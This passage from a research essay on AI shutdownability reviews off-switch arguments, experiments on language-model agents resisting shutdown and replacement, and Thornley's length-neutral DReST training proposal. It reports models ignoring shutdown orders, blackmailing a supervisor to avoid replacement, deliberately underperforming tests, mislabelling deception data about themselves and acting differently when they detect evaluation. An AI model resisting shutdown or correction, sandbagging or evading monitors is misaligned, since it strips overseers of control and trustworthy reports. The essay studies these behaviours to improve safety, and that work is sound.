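Neth accepts that an assistant with reasonable starting beliefs is right not to defer when it is this confident, but points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. If the assistant's starting beliefs determine whether it defers, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

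Neth shows that deference can fail, but not how often it would. The hotel example also has low stakes. If the original act has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −100, the robot waits as long as the human errs less than about 34% of the time. When the possible loss is only 10, that threshold falls to 5%. Deference is therefore more robust when the agent recognises that a mistake could do great harm, and least reliable when the agent is wrongly confident that it couldn't.

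### A shutdown request as evidence

Thorstad uses similar reasoning to answer Thornley's theorem that agents which prefer their shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. He distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that would otherwise stay on may shut down when asked, because the request is a credible sign that continuing could be disastrous.

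Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that continuing its work will cause a disaster worth −200, and that otherwise the work is worth 9. Being off is worth 0. Without a shutdown request, continuing is worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 200, or about 6.9, so the agent stays on. Suppose also that its operators would request a shutdown 90% of the time if a disaster were coming and 5% of the time if not. After a request, the chance of disaster rises to about 15% and continuing is worth about −23, so the agent complies.

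The agent also has a reason not to block such requests in advance. Its work is worth about 8.3 on average if it leaves its operators free to make them and always complies, compared with 6.9 if it prevents them. This is the same situation as in the off-switch game, with the request as the human's signal.

For the argument to hold, the agent must think a disaster is possible, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. It must also think that its operators know something it doesn't and seldom request a shutdown without good reason. If they requested a shutdown half the time when nothing was wrong, a request would raise the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to only about 1.8%. Carrying on would still be worth about 5.3, so the agent would ignore the request. An agent that had investigated the danger itself and trusted its own findings might ignore it too.

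The agent must also care about the harm, and an agent that counts only repaired faults does not. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects agents to ignore emphatic warnings should defend the assumption that those agents will be either badly confused about human preferences and morality or largely unconcerned with them. He points out that this is a much stronger claim than saying that agents won't always do what people want, since his dog sometimes disobeys him and he still doesn't expect it to eat him.

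This is a reasonable demand, but Thorstad's argument is about requests to prevent a catastrophe. Operators also shut agents down to save money or install a newer version, and an agent that knows this is why it is being shut down learns nothing about danger from the request. His other point matters more in these cases: an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences will distinguish between preventing a shutdown that someone has requested and preventing one that no one has. Thornley's theorem does not apply to such an agent. It would comply because it values doing what its operators ask, even if it were certain that its work was safe and that it could do more good by staying on.

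## What tests of language-model agents show

According to the arguments so far, an agent should resist shutdown when it has work left that nobody else would do as well, when interfering loses it little, and when it doesn't take the request as a sign that something is wrong. Researchers have now put language models in situations like this. Some models do resist, but they might do so for reasons other than the ones in the argument. Five explanations are common, and they predict different things:

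| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Completing the current task | The agent resists while work remains, and stops resisting once the work is done or someone else will do it |
| A general drive to survive | The agent resists even with no work left, and resists more when it has more to lose |
| Imitation of human text | The agent behaves like the character that the prompt describes, whatever it would gain |
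| Ambiguous instructions | The agent complies once its instructions make clear that shutdown comes first |
| Awareness of being tested | The agent behaves differently when it takes the situation to be real |

The old argument supports the first explanation directly, but it supports the second only if training has given the agent a lasting goal. An agent that has no goal beyond its current task has no instrumental reason to keep running after that task ends.

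### Interrupting a series of problems

Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message saying that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

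The researchers then added a simple instruction to allow the shutdown, which reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that the model should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when they wrote that the shutdown instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

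DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. They used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. The model complied in 7% of runs with no advance warning. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions said that a shutdown message might come and that the model should comply, and to 100% when they also explained how to comply and said that complying took precedence over everything else. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. All three models complied just as reliably when the instructions added that the model would be wiped and replaced.

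A strong drive to survive should have shown up in that last version, but the instruction could have outweighed a weak one. The team therefore concluded that the test had too many confounding factors to be good evidence about survival drives, and did not rule out such drives.

The researchers' explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous, is compatible with the old argument. In the runs where Gemini had been warned but still didn't comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the maths task or at least keep its progress. This is an instrumental reason to stay on, and the ambiguity explains why no other instruction outweighed it.

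Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Some see a large difference between a goal that a user gives a model and one that the model carries between conversations, because users can limit the first kind by telling the model that shutdown takes priority. Others reply that a model could work out in every conversation that staying on helps with its current goal, and that nobody can write instructions against every harmful act that might help. Both views are partly right. The results support the first view when the instructions mention shutdown, but they provide little evidence about kinds of interference that nobody thought to forbid.

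### When the work is finished or cancelled

The DeepMind team also asked the models to shut down after they had submitted their answers. The instructions no longer said that shutdown took precedence, but Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 of its runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs.

This tests the horizon premise. Once the task is done, the agent gains nothing by staying on, so under the inequality for resisting shutdown it should comply. A model with a goal that extended beyond the task would still have had a reason to stay on. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate in this setting is probably below 0.3%.

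However, moving the request to the end also removes the conflict between the two instructions, so ambiguity explains this result equally well. In the runs with clear instructions, Gemini complied even though work remained, which an agent pursuing only the task would not have done. The models seem to have treated the task as one instruction among several, and to have resisted when it was unclear which took priority.

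In a further test of the horizon premise, Biyani and colleagues inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks and sessions, and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The requests included a direct order to stop, a notice that a production system was down, and a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. Non-compliance was lowest after the cancellation notice in all three of their settings. In sessions recorded from real developers, it was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% after a direct order to stop. This is consistent with the horizon premise, because an agent whose task has been cancelled has nothing left to achieve by continuing.

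The effect of the request's timing is less clear. The earlier example of an agent designing a bridge suggests that resistance should rise as delivery approaches. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, non-compliance rose unsteadily from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end, and more agents wrote that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. In the developers' sessions it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. This is weak evidence either way, because the position of a message in a recording is only a rough measure of how much work is left.

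### Requests that look like attacks

Another likely cause of the fall towards the end of the Terminal-Bench tasks is that models found the later requests less suspicious. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest non-compliance rate there, 11.7%. Its rate fell from 21.6% for the earliest requests to 2.9% for the latest, mostly because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious. Across all models, suspicion was the stated reason in 38.6% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, while models put the task first in 22% and mentioned being nearly finished in 5.4%.

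An agent can reasonably suspect that a shutdown request is fake, because attackers hijack agents by hiding commands in the files and web pages they read. When Biyani and colleagues took away the tool for checking a request's signature, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. For each model, they also hid 32 fake shutdown requests in the data it was reading. Qwen obeyed none and Fable 5 obeyed one, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely refused a real request, obeyed 26.

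A high rate of refusal without a signature check may therefore reflect caution about attacks rather than self-preservation. But caution can't explain every case, because in the developers' sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some of these may have been errors, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses there, the agent agreed to stop, asked for no delay, and then chose the action for postponing.

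### Whether agents protect themselves or their work

Zhang and colleagues designed SurvAIval to separate these motives. An agent with simulated tools finds that solving somebody's problem will also harm the agent, and a simulated human then leaves the decision to it. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent must report that its own dose checks are faulty, which will lead to its deactivation. They define self-preservation to include resisting restrictions and retraining as well as shutdown and replacement, and they count episodes in which the agent only hesitates or protests before complying. In 70% of the episodes they counted, though, the human didn't get the needed outcome.

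The rates vary widely, even among recent models, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had some of the lowest rates, and when they did resist, they only argued or delayed. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, but in 43% of those episodes it handed the decision back to the human, which Zhang and colleagues admit can be reasonable.

The reason that resisting agents gave most often was what would happen to them (37% of cases), followed by the task (30%) and the interests of other people (19%). A stated reason may not be the real one, so it is more informative to see how the cases changed when the researchers changed the scenario. They did this in 12 scenarios, changing one of eight pressures at a time. Three of the changes bear most directly on the argument:

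| Scenario | Agent blocked the outcome | Agent resisted and cited its own fate | Agent resisted and cited the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pressures high | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Agent faces restriction, not deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Someone else will cover the work | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| A better successor is available | 19% | 9% | 9% |

When someone else would cover the work, cases of resistance in which the agent cited the task fell by half, as the argument predicts for an agent that wants the work done. Cases in which the agent cited its own fate didn't change. If those agents had wanted to survive only to complete the task, they should have resisted less too, so this is some of the best evidence that completing the task doesn't explain all the resistance. Having a better successor available should also have reduced resistance, but the fall from 24% to 19% could be due to chance.

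Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that involved the same decision but differed in who would bear the consequences. In one pair, agents labelled transcripts to train a deception detector. They labelled deceptive transcripts as honest in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agents themselves, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In another pair, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no effect.

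Two other pairs suggest the opposite. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes. The rate rose to 54% when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, although the agent could have protected the notes by telling the human about them. When a budget cut required agents to remove a service, they resisted in 64% of episodes if the service was an ordinary tool and in 51% if it was the agent itself. The difference may be due to chance, but agents clearly didn't protect themselves more than the tool, so the 51% is not strong evidence of a survival drive.

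### Accepting a better successor

An agent that only wants its work done well should welcome a better replacement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this by showing them the same upgrade decision twice, telling them once that they were the system in use and once that they were the proposed successor. The successor's scores were always higher on average, by up to five percentage points. The self-preservation rate is the share of the 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when told it was that system, but recommended installing the new one when told it was the successor.

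Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 had the highest, at 77.7%. When they were the model in use, models often raised drawbacks of switching that the prompt hadn't mentioned, but dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the successor.

Some reluctance to switch is sensible when the improvement is small, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked each model to judge as an outsider. The models' verdicts in this role mostly matched those they gave as the successor. In the models with the highest rates, the distortion came mainly from the verdicts they gave as the system in use.

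Imitation seems the most natural explanation for this. Human writing is full of people defending their jobs and recommending themselves for new ones, and a model given either role may produce the arguments that go with it. The neutral comparison complicates this explanation a little, since the incumbent role distorted the verdicts more than the applicant role did. The goal of completing the task can't explain the behavior, because the better system would complete it better. The behavior also doesn't look much like a lasting drive to protect a particular model, because the same model argued for whichever system the prompt called "you".

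Instructions had a strong effect here too. Telling one version of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement reduced its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%. The same instruction reduced the rate from 33.2% to 3.2% in a version trained to reason at length. Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old model reduced the first version's rate to 67.9%. The reasoning version's rate fell by half, to 16.7%, but its original rate varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of about 15 points) that the drop may be due to chance.

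A low rate of self-preservation can be a bad sign. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some that scored lower than it did. Such an agent would be easy to shut down, but it would be bad at judging when to hand over its work.

In the best-known case of resistance to replacement, which Thorstad describes, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the researchers gave the models no goal of their own, and the emails said that the replacement had the same goals and would perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that they couldn't verify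 the claim about the replacement's goals, which would be a reason to resist on the old argument. Others wrote simply that self-preservation was critical.

### Characters in a story

The blackmail test has a secret, a deadline and a threat, like a thriller, and a model trained on human text could be continuing the story. If so, a more dramatic scenario should produce more resistance. Zhang and colleagues' results don't fit this well, because agents blocked the outcome in about 18% of episodes when the consequences were exaggerated into a disaster, down from 24%. But an exaggerated scenario may also be less believable, so the model could still be playing a character.

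The models' written reasoning suggests that they resisted for different reasons. Qwen3.8-27B kept referring to its assigned goal and planned to hide its actions in 17 of the 26 episodes in which it resisted and its reasoning was available. Zhang and colleagues think this looks more like playing an assigned role than protecting itself. Kimi K3 reasoned mainly about the users who depended on it in 47 of its 67 such episodes. gpt-oss-120b reasoned mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79, but told the human so in only 17 of those 35.

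It is hard to tell a survival drive from a convincing imitation of one by observing behaviour in a single scenario. Comparing scenarios would reveal the difference, because an imitation should disappear when the agent's role changes. Migliarini and colleagues found something like this when the role changed from incumbent to applicant. The difference may not matter to an operator trying to shut an agent down, since an agent playing a part can block a shutdown just as effectively.

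### Whether models recognise the tests

If models comply only because they know they are being tested, these tests will understate how often they would resist in real use. The blackmail test provides evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the samples in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was an evaluation.

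But recognising a test can also increase resistance. Without advance warning of a shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs in which it didn't comply. With advance warning, it failed to comply less often, but raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. If a model treats the shutdown as a puzzle, it may treat avoiding it as the right answer. OpenAI describes a similar confusion, in which a model correctly recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction rather than refusing it.

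In SurvAIval, recognizing a test made little difference to how agents behaved. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B called nearly every episode a test in their reasoning, but still resisted in 29% and 48% of those episodes, respectively. In a separate comparison, telling agents they were being evaluated reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise by using the developers' sessions. Two other language models rated how likely these sessions were to be evaluations. The average score was 0.79, close to the 0.81 for real transcripts from another collection and below the scores of about 0.95 or more for the two benchmarks. Non-compliance in the sessions was 1.4%, compared with 0.8% on SWE-bench and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. This gives no sign of widespread hidden resistance, but the settings differ in too many other ways to rule it out.

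### From current models to future ones

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and he doesn't expect anyone to deny that some future ones will. He objects to the further conclusion that future systems will probably resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons for not drawing it from Schlatter and colleagues' study:

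- Continuing with the maths problems wouldn't have caused any significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Once the models had been told to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4.
- The DeepMind team eliminated resistance in three leading models with clearer instructions.

The second and third reasons are now weaker. The later studies cover many more tasks, and all 15 models in SurvAIval showed some self-preservation. The fourth still matters, but clearer instructions don't always make agents stop. Some agents in Biyani and colleagues' tests continued after confirming a plain order to stop.

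Thorstad's first reason remains strong. Some of SurvAIval's scenarios involve harm to people, but in others agents resisted because they were protecting people, as with the clinic's notes. An agent that keeps running to save a clinic's notes might readily stop if it learned that its own work was dangerous. But current agents have few chances to benefit from resisting, and none of these tests gives them a long-term project of their own, so low rates of resistance are weak evidence about agents that have such a project.

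Most of the tests also begin after someone has decided to stop or change the agent. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operators into never requesting a shutdown would score as perfectly compliant.

### Whether training produces goals that outlast the task

How well the tests predict the behavior of future agents depends largely on where those agents get their goals. If their goals come only from instructions, resistance to shutdown should end when the task does, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If training also gives them goals, they could have reasons to avoid shutdown that don't come from any user's instructions.

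Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far versions of o3 pursued one such goal, approval from the grader, which is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. The versions were saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

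The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So by the end of training, the model's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

This shows that training can give a model an aim that differs from its users' instructions, but it doesn't show that the aim extends beyond the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", which wants only a high score on its current training episode. Such an agent might resist a shutdown that would lower its score, but it would comply if it thought the grader rewarded compliance, and it would have no reason to keep running after the episode. Højmark and colleagues contrast a model that wants approval for its own sake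 with one that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The second would have a lasting reason to preserve itself, and that reason would lead it to behave well while anyone was supervising it.

Their measure counts both kinds as reward-seeking. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who examined o3's reasoning at the end of this kind of training recalls that people often found the results less concerning because they thought the model cared only about reward within the episode. The researcher thinks "we can't tell what it is".

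It is also unclear how common reward-seeking will be. *Physics of RL* argues from a simple mathematical model that more varied training makes it more likely. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at first can dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which researchers can use to test such claims. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how developers train a model rather than follow from reinforcement learning in general.

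A more direct test would give a model a lasting goal through training and then ask it to shut down when it had no task left. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the instructions. They recommend using their method on models deliberately trained to be misaligned, which they expect may resist shutdown more.

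## Agents with no preference about how long they run

If training can give an agent lasting goals that nobody intended, designers need a way to keep it from resisting shutdown whatever those goals are. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. The proposal grew out of three theorems about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button.

### Why most preferences lead to interference

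The first theorem is the one about choosing between Leave, Prevent and Cause when these acts change only the chance of a press. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It looks ahead, predicting what would follow each act.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between options it considers equally good.
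- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X.

Such an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers the button to stay unpressed and Cause if it prefers a press. Designers would have to make it indifferent to whether the button is pressed to keep it from doing either.

The second theorem shows how rarely they would succeed. It assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. It can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long run with three facts each, it must prefer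 a long run with four facts to that short run, and that short run to a long run with two. A difference of one fact is therefore enough to give it a reason to interfere. The compensating reward that Carey examined is fragile for the same reason, because it had to match exactly what the agent would lose by shutting down.

The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere with shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it spends tomorrow shut down or running without discovering anything. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. Making the agent less patient reduces what it will give up, but also makes it less useful, as with myopic objectives.

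Designers could instead train the agent to dislike tampering, which would break the third assumption. Thornley doubts this would be enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, threaten its operators or build a decoy button, because no simple rule identifies every kind of tampering. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an opportunity much larger than any in training. He therefore looks at the assumption of complete preferences.

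### Preferences with gaps

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a complete run up to shutdown. The fact-discovering agent would still prefer five facts to four if both runs were the same length. But it would have no preference between two runs of different lengths, even if the shorter one yielded nothing and the longer one yielded a million facts.

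People have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although they prefer mint with chips to mint without. If they considered pistachio and plain mint exactly equal, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. No single set of utilities can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, which need different utilities. The agent's gaps are wider than a person's. Adding raisins to the mint might be enough to make someone choose pistachio, but no change to a long run, however large, gives the agent a preference between it and a short one.

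In this proposal, an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random. The worry is that it might then choose at random whether to allow shutdown or resist it. Thornley replies that capable agents never choose between options that guarantee how long they will run. An attempt to block the shutdown button may fail, and operators may decide not to press it, so every action leaves some chance of each length. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that estimate, whatever evidence it saw, and might accept ruinous bets against that length.

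This reply is less reassuring for language models, which often take a situation as the prompt describes it. In Schlatter and colleagues' test, a message simply stated that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. A model trained to choose randomly between run lengths known with certainty might treat this as such a choice and resist shutdown half the time.

### Why the agent won't pay to stay on

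Preferential gaps between shorter and longer runs don't by themselves determine how an agent compares acts that make a long run more or less likely. Thornley needs a further principle: if an agent has no preference between several outcomes, it won't give anything up to shift probability between them. Suppose an ice cream shop picks each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours wouldn't give the server a dollar to make one of them more likely. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach this principle, because breaking it is wasteful. For example, an agent that fetches coffee would waste its user's money by bribing the barista to hand it one of two identical cups.

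The principle changes what the fault-repairing agent does. Suppose that blocking the shutdown command has a 1% chance of failing. The agent's options are then:

| | Chance that the run ends tonight | Repairs if it ends tonight | Repairs if it continues | Expected repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 50% | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Block the command | 1% | 0 | 9 | 8.91 |

An agent that maximises expected repairs blocks the shutdown command. A length-neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Working yields one more repair than blocking whether the run ends tonight or continues, so the agent works. Blocking would only make a long run more likely, and the agent won't give up a repair for that. For the same reason, it won't give up a repair to be shut down.

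Thornley proves that an agent with no preference about how long it runs never resists shutdown when some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good as resisting for every possible run length and better for at least one. He thinks this condition almost always holds, because time and computing power spent on resistance can't go into the agent's work. Operators can make it hold more often by training the agent to dislike tampering. Even a weak aversion helps, because a longer run is no longer a reason for the agent to tamper.

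The agent also has to decide when neither option is better for every run length. Suppose it can earn its user $1 today, or invest and earn $3 tomorrow, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. Taking the dollar is better only if the run ends today. Under some further conditions, the agent adds up each option's utilities across the possible lengths without multiplying them by their probabilities. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Designers can give some lengths more weight, which makes the agent act as if early shutdown had whatever probability they choose.

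A length-neutral agent therefore resembles the hospital-records agent that planned as if it couldn't change its chance of shutdown, but it doesn't need a false model to behave this way. However, its fixed weights can lead it to choose the worse method. Suppose designers set them as if the hospital agent had a 1% chance of being stopped halfway. The fast method then scores 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and the careful method 7.96, so the agent uses the fast method. It still does so if its operators announce a 50% chance that they will stop it, even though the careful method is then better.

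### Rewarding a varied choice of length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train this behaviour, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent faces the same task many times in a row and can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before. On attempt *i*, its reward is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × (its score ÷ the best possible score for the length it chose)

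Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length in the series, and *k* is the number of lengths available. Dividing by the best possible score removes the advantage that long runs get from offering more to collect. The power of λ lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen more often than average and raises it for lengths chosen less often.

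Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths ten times in a row. On the next attempt, a perfect score earns about 0.59 in a long run and about 1.69 in a short one. Over 32 attempts, an agent that always chose the long run would average about 0.50 per attempt, while one that tossed a fair coin would average about 1.02. Strict alternation would also work, but the agent can't alternate without knowing its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random.

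Researchers measure the results in two ways. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which measures how unpredictable that choice is. If *p* is the probability of each length, it equals

−(the sum over lengths of *p* × log₂ *p*)

The entropy of an agent's choice between two run lengths is 1 bit at even odds, 0.47 bits at odds of 90 to 10, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the agent's score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose, averaged over its choices. An agent can therefore have perfect Usefulness while scoring much less than it would have in a longer run.

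### Results in gridworlds and language models

Thornley and colleagues showed that simple agents could learn both properties in small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested whether the behaviour carried over to new situations. Their agents moved around a grid collecting coins of different values, and could delay shutdown by stepping on a button. In October 2026 they reported revised results in an update to *Towards shutdownable agents*. These are the results for grids that the agents hadn't seen in training, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C:

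| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Choosing between the two run lengths with odds of about 79 to 21 would give a Neutrality of roughly 0.75, so the DReST agents' choices were varied but not even. Their higher Usefulness is more surprising. The agents with ordinary rewards did better on the training grids and worse on the new ones, so they seem to have overfitted. Practising runs of both lengths may have given the DReST agents more varied experience.

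The October update also corrects the language model results, because the order of the answer options had partly driven some of them. Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiments with larger models, random option orders and time to reason before answering. A typical training prompt asked the model to choose when it would be shut down and how good an analysis to deliver. If it chose shutdown after 50,000 steps, it could deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3, and if it chose 100,000 steps, one scoring 9 or 7. DReST rewarded it for choosing randomly between the 5 and the 9, the best score available for each shutdown time.

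On new kinds of task, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on Neutrality and at least 0.99 on Usefulness. Models with ordinary fine-tuning scored below 0.06 on Neutrality. Avoiding the plainly worse analysis is easy, so the high Usefulness scores mainly show that the training did no obvious damage.

A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence their shutdown, a choice they had never practised. In one example, a model writing a legal brief had a 65% chance of being shut down early and a 35% chance of being shut down later. The brief would score 3 if the shutdown came early and 9 if it came later. The model could spend time on a script that cut the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowered both scores by 2. The script raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a length-neutral agent should refuse it.

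Models trained with DReST gave something up to influence shutdown less often than models given ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was 5 to 20 percentage points when they stood to gain a lot by doing so, and 17 to 27 points when they stood to gain little. This suggests that the DReST models became only partly neutral. A fully neutral model would refuse however large the gain, and the ordinary models should have been at least as tempted by a large gain as by a small one, so full neutrality should have produced at least as big a difference when the gain was large. The prompts also stated the choices and probabilities outright, whereas an agent in the middle of a job would have to recognise that an act affected its shutdown.

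### When a longer run would do more good

In the example behind Thorstad's objection to length-neutral agents, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The agent needs the longer run to collect both coins. If it can collect one coin in a short run, a length-neutral agent that chooses each length half the time collects 1.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects two. If the long run offered 100 coins instead of two, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the ordinary agent would collect 100. Both agents have perfect Usefulness, because the measure does not count the coins the neutral agent misses by choosing a short run.

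Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected score would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximised expected score would have to prefer the longer run, and they want to remove that preference.

The loss could be even greater outside the grid. An agent that was uncertain about its shutdown and had to use a move to press the button wouldn't press it at all. Operators can avoid much of this loss by deciding how long the agent runs. The objection therefore matters most when an agent works without supervision and must recognise for itself that it needs more time.

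Thorstad also compares a length-neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. The dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley gives an example in which an agent makes the same kind of mistake. It can earn $1 for its user legally, with a 1% chance of being shut down afterwards, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it is still running the next day, it earns another $100. The legal option is worth $100 on average and stealing is worth $3. But the agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not it is shut down.

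Thornley replies that any agent whose values aren't fully aligned with ours will sometimes choose badly, and that this one at least lets its operators shut it down and retrain it. If they train it to value legality enough to reduce the utility of stealing from 2 to 0, the agent chooses to work instead. He concludes that designers need to get only one simple property right on the first attempt, and can correct the agent's other values later. This is an advantage, but it depends on the operators noticing bad behaviour before it does permanent harm. They also can't deter the agent by threatening to shut it down.

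### Removing people for other reasons

An agent with no preference about how long it runs can still prevent its shutdown by accident. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It would have built elsewhere if another site had been slightly better. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

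An agent with no preference about how long it runs would also delete its shutdown program if it needed the disk space, because the extra space would help with its work however long it runs.

The agent may also remove people who interfere with its work, because it is indifferent only to shutdown. An operator who takes away its tools or reduces its budget makes it less productive for the rest of its run without changing how long it runs. If stopping the operator takes few enough resources, the agent has the same reason to do so as any other agent with its goal.

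These agents' behaviour also depends on how shutdown is defined. Thornley defines it as the arrival of a particular signal, because he wants a robot that collects rubbish to wait for traffic to pass. Being hit by a car then makes a run worse but not shorter. Suppose the robot will receive the signal at step 5. If it crosses at once, it has an even chance of completing four units of work or none, an average of two. If it waits one step, it completes three for certain, so it waits. But under this definition, cutting the robot's power without sending the signal also counts as damage rather than shutdown, and the robot might give up some work to prevent it. Operators would have to make sure that every way of stopping the robot counted as a signal.

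An agent could also hand its work to other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley thinks this is unlikely, because exact copies would be neutral too, and building a capable agent that isn't neutral would require a training process that people could watch for. This reply is weaker if the agent can give the work to an existing model that nobody has trained to be neutral.

### Arranging which runs are long

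A length-neutral agent is indifferent to how likely a long run is, but it wants its long runs to be good on average. It can sometimes raise that average by changing which runs become long.

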